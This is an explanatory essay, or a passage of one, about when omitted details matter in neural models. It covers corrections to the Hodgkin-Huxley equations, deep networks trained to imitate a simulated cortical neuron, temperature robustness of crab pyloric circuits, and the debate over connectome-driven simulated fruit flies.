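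Later work supported their caution. Clay replaced n⁴ with n⁶ and then with n²⁵, each time adjusting the rates so that the steady potassium conductance at each voltage stayed roughly the same. The impulses calculated with the three exponents are almost identical. *Enhancing the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (2015) reports that a sixth power best fits an early independent set of potassium measurements. But none of these schemes can describe the molecules correctly. If the particles moved independently, as these schemes assume, their movement would produce a small current that jumps immediately when the voltage changes and then dies away. The current that other researchers recorded from potassium channels rises gradually instead.

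So the picture of the particles was wrong, but this made almost no difference to the calculated impulse. The schemes differ in how long the potassium current takes to start after a period at very negative voltages, well outside the range of an impulse. Within that range, the agreement between the schemes is good evidence that the details of the gating don't matter once the conductance is right, although it comes from comparing equations and not from altering real channels.

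Some facts about the molecules still matter. The rates and maximum conductances summarize what the molecules do, much as viscosity summarizes some of the molecular detail of a fluid. If a toxin blocks the sodium channels, g_Na falls to zero and the impulse disappears. A physiologist who knows this can put the new value into the equations, but the equations do not predict which substances will block the channels.

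Hodgkin and Huxley also limited their claim to the short-term responses of an isolated squid axon. Even at rest, the axon gains sodium and loses potassium, so a fiber that obeyed the equations would gradually run down. An isolated axon does run down, but in a living animal a molecular pump, which the equations omit, restores the balance. Clay reports that the pump has only minor effects on a single impulse, so the equations can leave it out when modeling a few milliseconds of activity, but not when modeling an axon over a squid's lifetime.

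### The axon that fires only once

Most of the 1952 comparisons used brief shocks or weak currents. When a strong current lasts longer, the original equations produce a train of impulses, but Clay reports that the real axon fires only once, however strong or long the current is. This matters to the squid because, as *Regulatory Evolution and Voltage-Gated Ion Channel Expression in Squid Axon* explains, a single impulse makes its mantle contract completely, and the contraction propels the animal away from danger.

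A tester who used only brief pulses might have missed the problem. *Optimal Stimulus Shapes for Neuronal Excitation* compares the original equations with a later version that correctly fires once, and finds that both describe the response to brief pulses about equally well.

The extra impulses can be eliminated without adding an omitted molecule to the model. In 2008, Clay, Paydarfar and Forger did so by changing a single parameter of the potassium current, according to *Model of Type 3 firing in neurons (Clay et al 2008)*, an entry in ModelDB, an online library of neuron models. Clay had earlier obtained the same result by correcting the formula for the potassium current and reducing the maximum sodium conductance from 120 to 65 millisiemens per square centimeter. Correcting the potassium current was not enough by itself. Independent evidence supported reducing the sodium conductance. Later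 experimenters had used less sodium in the bath to limit a measurement error, and their recordings implied a sodium current only about half as large.

Both repairs keep the original variables, so the original equations resemble the toy model at a sum of 6, where the variable was adequate but the rule that used it was wrong. However, the repairs change different currents, so we cannot tell where the mistake was just from the axon firing once. *Neuronal excitability and parameter variability in the Hodgkin-Huxley model* gives another reason to suspect the parameter values. It simulates the equations with varied parameters and finds that single firing is the most common pattern.

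Some other discrepancies do come from omissions. Potassium leaving the axon builds up in a narrow gap between its membrane and the surrounding cells. Clay estimates that one impulse raises the concentration there from 10 to about 16 millimolar. With the corrected potassium current but no buildup, the calculated voltage falls to −80 millivolts after the impulse, while the recorded voltage stays near −70. Adding the buildup makes the two almost indistinguishable. The original equations probably masked part of this effect because their potassium current stops at −72 millivolts, close to where the recorded voltage stays.

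The squid axon also has a small persistent sodium current, most of which flows through channels that the equations leave out. Clay finds no clear role for it at the normal pH inside the axon, about 7.2, but above pH 7.8 it makes the axon fire repeatedly without any stimulus. The current may well not matter to the axon's firing at normal pH, but that conclusion does not hold at every pH.

### A deep network in place of a cortical cell

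Modelers have since applied similar equations to many other cells, usually by dividing the cell into small compartments, each with its own voltage and currents. In 2011, Etay Hay and colleagues published one such model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron deep in the cortex. The model has hundreds of compartments, with 12 kinds of ion channel in its dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other neurons. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained networks to reproduce the model's responses.

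The training data came from a simulated cell that received random signals at synapses, the contacts between neurons, all over its dendrites. The signal rates rose and fell over periods ranging from 10 to 1,000 milliseconds, so that the data would cover many different situations. At its heaviest, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each active four times a second. The cell fired about once a second on average.

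The network received only a record of which synapses had been active in each millisecond of the recent past, and it predicted the voltage at the cell body and the probability of a spike, or impulse, in the current millisecond. It had no ion channels, dendrites or differential equations. On new random inputs of the same kind, a seven-layer version accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts.

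Beniaguev and colleagues report the AUC for the network's spike predictions, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Simulated cell | Network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neuron that adds its inputs and fires at a threshold | one hidden unit | 0.9971 |
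| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | one hidden layer | 0.9913 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | four layers | 0.9959 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | one hidden layer | 0.9769 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | seven layers | 0.9911 |

The current through NMDA receptors, which are molecules at excitatory synapses, lasts tens of milliseconds and depends on the local voltage, which neighboring synapses affect. The effect of one signal therefore depends on which others arrive nearby and when. A network with one hidden layer matched a simulated cell without these receptors as well as the seven-layer network matched the cell with them.

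Beniaguev and colleagues also increased the input to keep the altered cell firing once a second, so the receptors may not account for all of the difference, though they still seem the more likely cause of most of it. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that matching the complete cell takes a network of five to eight layers. As the earlier version points out, this depth is an upper limit on the cell's complexity, because a smaller network that training failed to find might also suffice.

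An AUC of 0.99 is also less impressive than it looks, because spikes are so rare. At the threshold that Beniaguev and colleagues used to turn scores into predicted spikes, the network gives a false alarm in 0.2% of the milliseconds without a spike. With about 999 such milliseconds in every second, that is roughly two false alarms for each real spike. Some may be near misses, since a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as a false alarm. But the conclusion about how large a network is needed still depends heavily on how much error a researcher accepts. Someone satisfied with an AUC of 0.977 could say that one hidden layer is enough even with the NMDA receptors.

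### Unusual inputs

Beniaguev and colleagues tested whether a network trained on random inputs would also work on more orderly ones, using a simulated mouse cell with nine synapses on a single branch. They trained a network with only four hidden units on random activity, then activated each synapse once, 5 milliseconds apart, in many different orders. Such evenly spaced sequences would hardly ever occur in the training data. The network's predicted peak voltages correlated with the simulated ones at 0.99, compared with 0.86 for a formula that earlier researchers had proposed for these sequences. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* reports that the network for the whole layer 5 cell also generalized well to inputs far outside its training distribution.

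Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, had more mixed results with a different type of network. They trained it on a simple simulated neuron whose excitatory synapses all had the same strength, then tested it with synapses of varying strength. It still predicted 91% of the spikes, about the same share as before, but 31% of its predicted spikes were false, compared with 16% on more ordinary test inputs.

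Tests like these show that the network matches the simulation over a wider range of inputs. They do not change anything inside the simulated cell, so they provide little evidence about what the network would predict after such a change.

### A mechanism that has no part of its own in the model

NMDA receptors matter to the cell's behavior, since removing them changes the cell so much that a far simpler network can imitate it. No part of the seven-layer network represents an NMDA receptor, but the receptors' effects are spread over its weights.

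A model does not need to represent a mechanism explicitly if it can reproduce the mechanism's contribution in some other way. Conditional irrelevance is a stronger condition, and the NMDA receptors do not meet it. The model's variables are the record of synaptic input. If we remove the receptors but keep that record the same, the cell's output changes, while the network's output stays the same because its input has not changed.

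The match can be very good despite this because the starting condition and the signals received since then determine the state of every receptor in the simulation. The training data therefore contain no cases in which the receptors differ but the starting condition and input history do not, just as the mornings by the sea contained almost no variation in air pressure. As a result, the network never has to represent the receptors separately from the input.

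The match does support the claim that one omitted detail matters little, namely any traces that older signals may leave in the cell. The network receives only a limited stretch of recent input, and the input before that stretch varied freely in the data. Any such traces must therefore make little difference to the cell's output once the recent signals are known, at least for inputs like those tested.

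In a simple simulated neuron, Oláh and colleagues shifted by 10 millivolts the voltages at which the potassium channels open. Their network had no setting for these channels, so they retrained its upper layers for ten minutes on recordings from the altered simulation. The network's voltage then shifted in the right direction. This is a convenient way to speed up an existing simulation, but it requires examples of how the altered cell behaves, which is what a researcher would usually want the model to predict. With equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's, the researcher could shift the potassium rates and calculate the result.

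### Omissions that a copy inherits

All these figures compare a network with a simulation. Let N be the network's output, S the simulation's and E the real cell's, for the same input. Then

|N − E| ≤ |N − S| + |S − E|.

More training can reduce the first term on the right, the difference between the network and the simulation. It does not change the second, the difference between the simulation and the cell, because the network is trained only on data from the simulation.

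A network trained to copy the original equations for the squid axon perfectly would predict a train of impulses in response to a long, strong current, whereas the real axon fires once. Testing the network on held-out data would not reveal the error, because those data would come from the same equations. A larger network or longer training would not correct it either, since the network already matches the equations.

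The network that copies the layer 5 cell inherits omissions from the simulation in the same way. The simulated synapses have fixed strengths, so the cell cannot learn from its inputs. The simulation also has no hormones, no glial cells and no chemical signals that alter the channels over minutes or hours. The network's success without these features is not evidence that a cell in a living brain could do without them. At most, it shows that the simulation's output, for inputs like those tested, can be predicted without calculating all its currents.

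Training on recordings from real cells would avoid errors in the simulation, but the network would also learn the effects of the experimental conditions. Hodgkin and Huxley suspected that the resting voltage of their isolated axons was closer to zero than in a living squid. They calculated from their equations that a 12-millivolt correction would make the impulse rise faster and remove the small oscillations after it. A network trained on isolated axons would learn to produce those oscillations and would still pass any test on other isolated axons.

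Ido Aizenbud and colleagues trained networks of various depths to copy simulated pyramidal cells from layers 2 and 3 of the human and rat cortex. At each depth, the AUC was lower for the human cell than for the rat cell. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, interpret this as evidence that the human cell transforms its inputs in a more complex way. Another reason to expect such a difference is that the dendrites of a simulated human cell can produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes (strong local responses) at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell.

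But the networks rank two simulations, and the ranking will hold for the real cells only if the simulations include the mechanisms that matter most to it, or if their omissions affect both species in much the same way. This is not safe to assume, because the species differ in their ion channels as well as in the size of their dendrites. Shapira and colleagues describe h-channels, which are prominent in human dendrites but not in those of mice. In another simulation, these channels help theta rhythms, of several cycles per second, travel from the dendrites to the cell body. If a modeler left them out of a simulated human cell, a network could copy that simulation perfectly and still transmit too little of the rhythm.

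## A crab's motor circuit: the same rhythm from different ion channels

Healthy animals differ in their ion channels, much as the kettle's molecules moved differently each morning. The more channels of one type a neuron has, the greater the strength, or maximum conductance, of the current they carry. Marder (2023) reports in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* that these strengths differ two- to sixfold between crabs, even in the same identified neuron. Yet these neurons produce much the same rhythm in every crab.

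### Three kinds of neuron taking turns

The neurons are part of the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles involved in digestion. This rhythm runs continuously throughout the animal's life, according to *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit* (Stein, Torres and colleagues, 2023).

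Each cycle has three phases. A pacemaker of three electrically connected neurons fires a burst of impulses, which inhibits the other neurons. When the burst ends, a neuron called LP rebounds from the inhibition and fires a burst. Then a group of five to eight PY neurons fires, and the pacemaker starts the next cycle. LP fires first partly because the pacemaker inhibits it mainly through a fast synapse, whose effect soon wears off, but inhibits the PY neurons mainly through a slower one.

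Physiologists describe a neuron's timing by its phase, the fraction of the cycle that has passed when its burst begins or ends. In lobsters the cycle averages about 1.5 seconds. LP starts its burst about 53% of the way through the cycle, and the PY neurons start theirs at about 76%.

### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely a circuit's channel and synapse strengths must be set to produce this rhythm. They simulated the circuit as three neurons, one of each kind, using Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with its own set of channel strengths. Each of the seven synapses could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to a level that practically fixes the receiving neuron's voltage. They simulated all 20,250,000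 combinations.

About 20% of these circuits produced the three bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length and phase of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. All 150 combinations of neurons occurred among these circuits, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always very weak, as it is in real animals.

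This standard was fairly loose, since it allowed cycles of 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others that differed from one of these by less than 10% in all 15 features. They found 534 circuits similar to the fast one, 633 similar to the medium one and 207 similar to the slow one. Most synapse strengths still varied over the full range within each group, but the groups had different versions of the pacemaker, which largely sets the length of the cycle.

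The strengths do matter, because almost 98% of the combinations failed to meet the lobster standard. Saying that they do not matter among the successful circuits is trivial, since those circuits were selected for having the right rhythm. The informative result is how much the successful circuits differ from one another.

Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, used a neural network to estimate which values of 31 channel and synapse strengths were compatible with a recording from one crab. Many of the strengths could take almost any value in the range considered, but only in certain combinations. When the researchers chose each strength independently from its own set of plausible values, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm. When they fixed all but two strengths of a working circuit,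 the remaining two had to lie in a narrow band, and a change in one could often compensate for a change in the other. They also found a continuous path of working circuits between two very different ones, but moving off the path in the wrong direction quickly destroyed the rhythm.

For the same reason, a modeler cannot rely on strengths averaged across several animals. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two strengths is close to 9. Strengths of 1 and 9 work, as do 9 and 1, but their averages, 5 and 5, have a product of 25. Marder describes a group of 164 model neurons that each fired a single impulse per burst, while a model with their average strengths fired three.

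So a modeler can leave out which of the working combinations an animal has. Some models of the rhythm leave out much more. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes the circuit as three abstract units with 15 adjustable numbers and no ion channels, and uses a genetic algorithm to find values that produce the right sequence of bursts. If such a model succeeds, it shows that the sequence can arise without ion channels. But like the network that copies the layer 5 cell, it cannot predict the effect of blocking a channel.

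Simulations also can't show that real circuits vary as widely as the simulated ones. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examined the conclusion that they do. The two- to sixfold spread measured between crabs is more direct evidence of variation, but it is much narrower than the two orders of magnitude covered by synapse strengths in the simulations.

### Cooling 1,270 neurons that all burst

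A crab's body temperature varies with the water around it, which in summer shallows can range from 8 to 24°C in a day. Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, removed the stomach's nervous system from seven crabs, kept it alive in saline, and warmed it from 7 to 23°C. The rhythm became about four times as fast, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but the phases hardly changed.

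This is surprising because warming affects different processes by different amounts. Biologists express the effect as a Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up or grows for every 10°C of warming. If every conductance and every rate in a circuit had the same Q10, warming would only make the circuit run faster. But Tang and colleagues measured a Q10 of 1.9 for the strength of one potassium current, the A current, and 3.8 for the rate at which it shuts off. From 7 to 23°C, the current therefore becomes almost three times as strong but shuts off about eight times as fast.

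To find out whether any bursting neuron would cope with such changes, they generated 1,270 model neurons with different channel strengths, all of which burst at 23.5°C. They then simulated each one at 19, 15, 11 and 7°C, using a Q10 of 2 for every channel's opening and closing rates. Only 60.5% burst at every temperature and sped up steadily with warming, as the crab's pacemaker does. Of the others, some slowed down with warming, and some fired continuously in the cold. One fired continuously at 7°C, burst at 11°C, fired continuously again at 15°C, and burst at 19°C and above.

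All the model neurons had the same sensitivity to temperature, so their different responses must have come from their different channel strengths. A modeler who tested them only at 23.5°C would have accepted about 500 models that behave unlike the crab's pacemaker at temperatures the crab may encounter later the same day. But the study required only that the models burst, and they may already have differed in other ways at 23.5°C. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models that behave almost identically at that temperature.

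### Circuits that use different currents at 10 and 25°C

Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, imposed a stricter requirement on whole circuits. They started with 36 circuits that had different channel and synapse strengths but all produced the rhythm at 10°C. For each one, they found Q10 values that preserved the rhythm at 15, 20 and 25°C. They also checked intermediate temperatures, because 2 of 40 models that kept the rhythm at those temperatures failed in between.

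In the finished circuits, the phases stayed nearly constant from 10 to 25°C while the currents producing them changed. In one pacemaker at 10°C, the A current contributed heavily to bringing the voltage back down after the last impulse of a burst. As the temperature rose, another potassium current, which depends on calcium inside the cell, gradually replaced it and was dominant at 25°C. Nobody could have inferred this change from the order and phases of the bursts.

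Alonso and Marder then removed one current at a time. These are the results for two of the circuits:

| Current removed | At 10°C | At 25°C |
|---|---|---|
| A current, in one circuit | the rhythm breaks down and becomes irregular | the rhythm is almost normal, but PY bursts irregularly |
| Calcium-dependent potassium current, in another circuit | the rhythm slows but continues | all activity stops |

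Deleting a current from a simulation is the same as leaving it out of a model. Someone who modeled the second circuit at 10°C without the calcium-dependent current would get a slow but recognizable rhythm, and might well decide that the current was a minor detail. But the same model would be silent at 25°C.

For most of the currents, removing the current had different effects at 10 and 25°C in about half of the 36 circuits. But removing the H current, which opens at very negative voltages and helps a neuron recover from inhibition, silenced every circuit at both temperatures. These results come from simulations, so they show that a current's importance can depend this strongly on temperature, but not how often it does in crabs.

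### How real circuits fail in the heat

Experiments on living tissue show a similar divergence. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, used a drug to block the synapses through which other neurons influence the pacemaker. They heated 14 isolated pacemakers from 11 to 31°C. The variation in frequency between animals did not change significantly up to 19°C, but increased sharply above that. Three pacemakers kept speeding up to 31°C, four leveled off or slowed down, and seven stopped.

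They stopped in different ways. In some preparations, the voltage swings gradually shrank while their frequency stayed high. In others, full-sized swings ended abruptly. One pacemaker held at 35°C repeatedly switched between full-sized swings and none.

Rinberg and colleagues found that a very simple model with three currents can fail in both ways. If the outward current was strong at 11°C, heating made the swings shrink away, and if it was weak, they ended abruptly. Even models whose frequencies were within 5% of one cycle per second at 10 to 11°C could fail at different temperatures or in different ways. This answers the doubt about Tang and colleagues' neurons, at least in a simplified model. Differences in current strength could plausibly explain the experiments too, but Rinberg and colleagues did not know the currents in the real pacemakers in detail, so they could not match each failure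 to a particular set of strengths.

The complete circuit also fails in varied ways. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports that circuits from different crabs respond alike to moderate warming but fail differently at more extreme temperatures. In one preparation at 31°C, the recorded pacemaker neuron was silent and LP nearly so, while PY fired continuously. Cooling it to 11°C restored the normal rhythm, so the heat had not simply destroyed the cells.

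### Choosing a stress test that separates circuits

A stress test cannot separate circuits if they all survive it or all fail. Let p be the share of circuits that keep their rhythm under some stress. If we pick two circuits at random from a large group, the chance that one keeps its rhythm and the other loses it is

2p(1 − p).

A single test with two outcomes separates at most half of the pairs, which happens when p is one half. Cooling the 1,270 neurons, with p = 0.605, separates about 48% of pairs, close to that maximum. Removing the H current from Alonso and Marder's circuits separates no pairs, because it silences every circuit.

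In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) built 7,690 circuits, each made of two neurons that inhibit each other and fire in alternation. The circuits had different channel strengths, but in all of them the two neurons' bursts began almost exactly half a cycle apart. They then changed the strength of one type of channel in one of the neurons in 15 steps, either down to zero or up to twice its original value. They scored each circuit from 0 to 1 by how well it kept its half-cycle timing across the steps.

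Strengthening the fast calcium current left most circuits nearly unaffected, and weakening the H current disrupted most of them, so neither test distinguished the circuits well. Weakening the slow calcium current distinguished them much better, because the scores were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1. This would have been hard to predict from the channel's role in a single cell, because the outcome depended on the whole circuit. Many changes to one neuron silenced the other neuron instead.

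It also helps to choose tests whose results are uncorrelated. If two tests each split the circuits in half, together they separate 75% of pairs when their results are independent, but only 50%, the same as one test alone, when their results always agree. In Onasch and Gjorgjieva's circuits, those that tolerated a weaker slow calcium current also tended to tolerate a stronger A current, probably because the two currents act at similar speeds in opposite directions, so running both tests adds little. Tolerance of a stronger A current, however, was nearly unrelated to tolerance of a weaker one.

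Whether a stress reveals differences between circuits depends as much on its severity as on its type. Warming the real pacemakers to 19°C would not have distinguished them, but by 31°C half of them had stopped. Recording how each one failed revealed more differences than counting the failures could. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* compares the effects of random changes to channels and to synapses in 100 models of the pyloric circuit. In every model, the rhythm was more sensitive to changes in the channels, so a test that alters synapses would generally have to alter them more to reveal a difference.

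A test that fails to tell circuits apart may still expose an omitted mechanism. Suppose a modeler leaves out the H current and adjusts the other currents until the rhythm looks right. Like O'Hagan's model without friction, this model predicts no change when the omitted mechanism is removed. If the real circuit falls silent, as Alonso and Marder's simulated ones did, the prediction is wrong. Blocking the current completely is therefore a good way to test whether it matters at all, but a partial block is more likely to show whether its exact strength matters.

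### When the animal never meets the stress

The cooling test on the 1,270 neurons stayed within the temperatures a crab normally meets, so a model of the crab's pacemaker that fails this test is a poor model, however well it does at 23.5°C. Most crabs, though, will never be as warm as 31°C. If circuits heated to that temperature fail in different ways, this shows that the circuits differ internally, but not that the differences affect a crab's digestion.

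From about 7 to 23°C, then, with all its channels working, the order and phases of a crab's rhythm depend little on which working combination of channel strengths it has. The failures at 31°C are consistent with this, but they contradict the broader claim that the strengths don't affect the circuit's behavior, and they would matter to anyone using a model to predict the effects of extreme heat. Similarly, a healthy crab may never lose a whole type of channel, but someone studying a toxin that blocks one needs to know how much the circuit relies on it.

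Ordinary and extreme conditions are not always easy to tell apart. Chemicals called neuromodulators change the strengths of currents and synapses during an animal's normal life, so partly weakening a current may be more natural than deleting it. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer of their circuits might qualify if they also had to work under such changes. Testing only the undisturbed rhythm could easily admit circuits that no living lobster could use.

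The range can also change from year to year. In the winter of 2011–2012, the water where Marder and colleagues' crabs lived was 6 to 8°C warmer than usual. Circuits from four of these crabs kept their rhythm to unusually high temperatures, and one reached seven cycles per second at 35°C before failing at 36°C. Marder reports that circuits studied in 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31°C. At 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature, the circuits looked normal in all of these years. Some of the differences seen at high temperatures may therefore depend on how warm the crabs' water has recently been, and claims about which temperatures a crab can tolerate may need revision after a warm winter.

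## A fly body driven by a worm's wiring diagram, and models built on the fly's own

The neurons in a crab's pyloric circuit can differ widely in channel strength from crab to crab, but they connect in much the same pattern. So a map of an animal's neural connections might be almost enough to reproduce its behavior. Such a map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Anatomists make one by cutting a brain into very thin slices, imaging them with an electron microscope and tracing each cell from slice to slice. In 2024 they completed a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons.

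*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists some of the many things a connectome leaves out, including how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes and how each neuron responds to current. To make a connectome move a simulated body, a modeler has to fill these gaps and also connect the brain to the muscles. If the body then moves like a fly, the cause may be the wiring or whatever the modeler added.

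### What moved Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup that hopes eventually to emulate human brains, released videos of a simulated fruit fly that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Two days later the company explained the system in a blog post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

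The brain model comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. The system repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the corresponding sensory neurons. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads. A program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates it into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". Controllers in the simulated body carry out the instructions, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

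Only some of this comes from the connectome:

| Part of the system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections among the brain's neurons | the fly connectome |
| Effect of a single synapse | one number, the same for all synapses, adjusted by trial and error |
| Sensory neurons for sugar and dust | earlier experiments on flies |
| Descending neurons that count as commands | a handful that earlier experiments had linked to particular behaviors |
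| How strongly each command affects the body | values that Eon chose by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | controllers trained beforehand to imitate real flies |

In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, turn a command into coordinated steps. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulates none of them. It also argues that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the entire simulated brain: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) similarly argues that a random signal generator could replace the brain, because the controllers keep the body stable and can turn almost any signal into a step.

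Neither critic built the alternative. But the researchers who made the simulated body had already published a video of it behaving very similarly with no connectome, so the prediction about the three rules seems safe. The video also shows a lot of activity in the fly's visual neurons, but Eon's post calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let us predict where the car will go without simulating its engine. This is a claim of conditional irrelevance, meaning that given the activity of these few neurons, nothing else in the brain affects the movement. The claim is true in the simulation because the body receives no other signals from the brain. It is doubtful for a real fly, which has over 1,000 descending neurons. As Eon acknowledges in its post,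 activating one command neuron in a fly can recruit many others.

The company's public claims were less careful than its post. The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) reports that Andregg cited "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining what it measured. When the reporter relayed experts' criticisms, Andregg still called the fly an upload but conceded that it was not a perfect replica and said that uploading comes in degrees. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Outsiders could not easily check how much the brain contributed. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released code for the brain model, which was already public, but not for the new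 part, the connection to the body.

### A worm's nervous system in a fly's legs

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*. In it, they made a simulated fly walk using the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons and no legs.

The simulated fly body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how fast these are changing. Brunton's team fed a random mixture of these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring what each neuron detects in a real worm. The activity then spread through the worm's network, with connection strengths based on the worm's synapse counts. A separate artificial neural network, the decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs.

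The team trained only the decoder. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward, in this case for moving the joints as real walking flies do. The resulting walk was highly realistic in both joint angles and leg coordination.

We can write the system as two equations. Let s be the sensor readings, r the activity of the worm's neurons, and a the forces on the legs:

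r(t + 1) = F(r(t), P s(t)) and a(t) = D(r(t)).

P is the random mixture, F is the worm's network, and D is the decoder. Training changes only D. Suppose we replace the worm's network with another whose activity is q, and that the activity of the worm's network, r, can be computed from q as r = G(q). A decoder that computes D(G(q)) will send exactly the same forces to the legs, so the fly will walk the same way. If the decoder can learn this combined function, any network that preserves the necessary information could produce the same walk. Success therefore shows that the worm's wiring preserved that information, but it doesn't show that the wiring resembles anything in a fly.

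Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have done just as well. Engineers use random networks this way in reservoir computing, where they leave the random connections fixed and train only the part that reads the network's activity. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to Eon's simulated body might also produce a walking fly.

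The sphinx walks realistically, yet it omits every neuron in the fly's brain and nerve cord. A realistic walk is therefore not enough to show that omitted mechanisms don't matter, because by that reasoning a fly's nervous system wouldn't matter to how the fly walks. Testing for a realistic walk can't distinguish a fly's nervous system from a worm's, at least when a modeler trains a flexible decoder to pass the test.

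Eon used a few hand-picked neurons to switch existing controllers on and off, while for the sphinx, Brunton's team trained a decoder on the activity of all the worm's motor neurons. In both systems, a separately trained component supplies the skill of walking.

Some later demonstrations resemble the sphinx more closely. In September 2026, after researchers released a male fly connectome that includes the nerve cord, hobbyists posted videos of simulated fly brains playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault found that some of these projects train a very flexible controller on top of the connectome, which makes the connectome "beside the point". The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one track and did not work on others.

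### The comparison that the sphinx lacks

The journal eLife published three reviews alongside *The digital sphinx*. The reviewers agreed that the warning was important but doubted that the experiment supported all of the paper's conclusions.

One reviewer objected that Brunton's team had only asserted that a random network would do as well, and asked them to test it, suggesting a random network in place of the worm's connectome, a shuffled version of the connectome, or some other simple dynamical system. Each would be a negative control, meaning a model known to be wrong, put through the same test to see whether the test rejects it. The sphinx is already a negative control for models of the fly, because a worm's wiring is certainly wrong for a fly, but not for the claim that wiring makes no difference at all.

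The worm's wiring may have helped. Worms crawl by bending their bodies rhythmically, and two reviewers pointed out that the decoder might have used a real rhythm generator in the worm's network. Flies are also thought to walk using such circuits, so the model might not be as meaningless as the paper says. If the fly body walked equally well with a shuffled network, this explanation would become unlikely. If it walked badly, the worm's wiring must contribute something useful, but that wouldn't make it a good model of the fly's wiring.

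An even simpler control would remove the worm's network and connect the sensors directly to the decoder. The sensors measure the position and speed of the legs, which may be enough for the decoder to determine where each leg is in its step. In that case the fly could walk realistically without any nervous system between its sensors and the decoder.

The reviewers also questioned whether the result would extend to other behaviors. Many different circuits can produce a rhythm, and one reviewer suspected that it would be much harder to make the worm's connectome support visual navigation or an internal compass. Another noted that nobody had measured how hard it is to imitate a stretch of walking, which might be quite easy. Researchers might therefore learn more from a brain model that matches a harder behavior, but they would need a negative control to find out.

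The third reviewer asked the most difficult question. Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was wrong, but if they had used a fly's brain and connected the sensors correctly, could they have told from the results whether the model was meaningful? The paper recommends building models from accurate biological parts and testing their predictions in experiments, but it gives no way to judge a trained model from its results alone. Two models from 2024 suggest a partial answer, because their predictions about particular neurons could easily have been wrong.

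### Switching single neurons on and off

The brain model in Eon's fly had already passed much harder tests without a body. Shiu and colleagues gave all 127,400 neurons the same rule. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of each connection is proportional to its number of synapses, and its sign depends on whether the sending neuron probably excites or inhibits others. The other constants came from earlier studies, except for the effect of a single synapse, which was the only free parameter.

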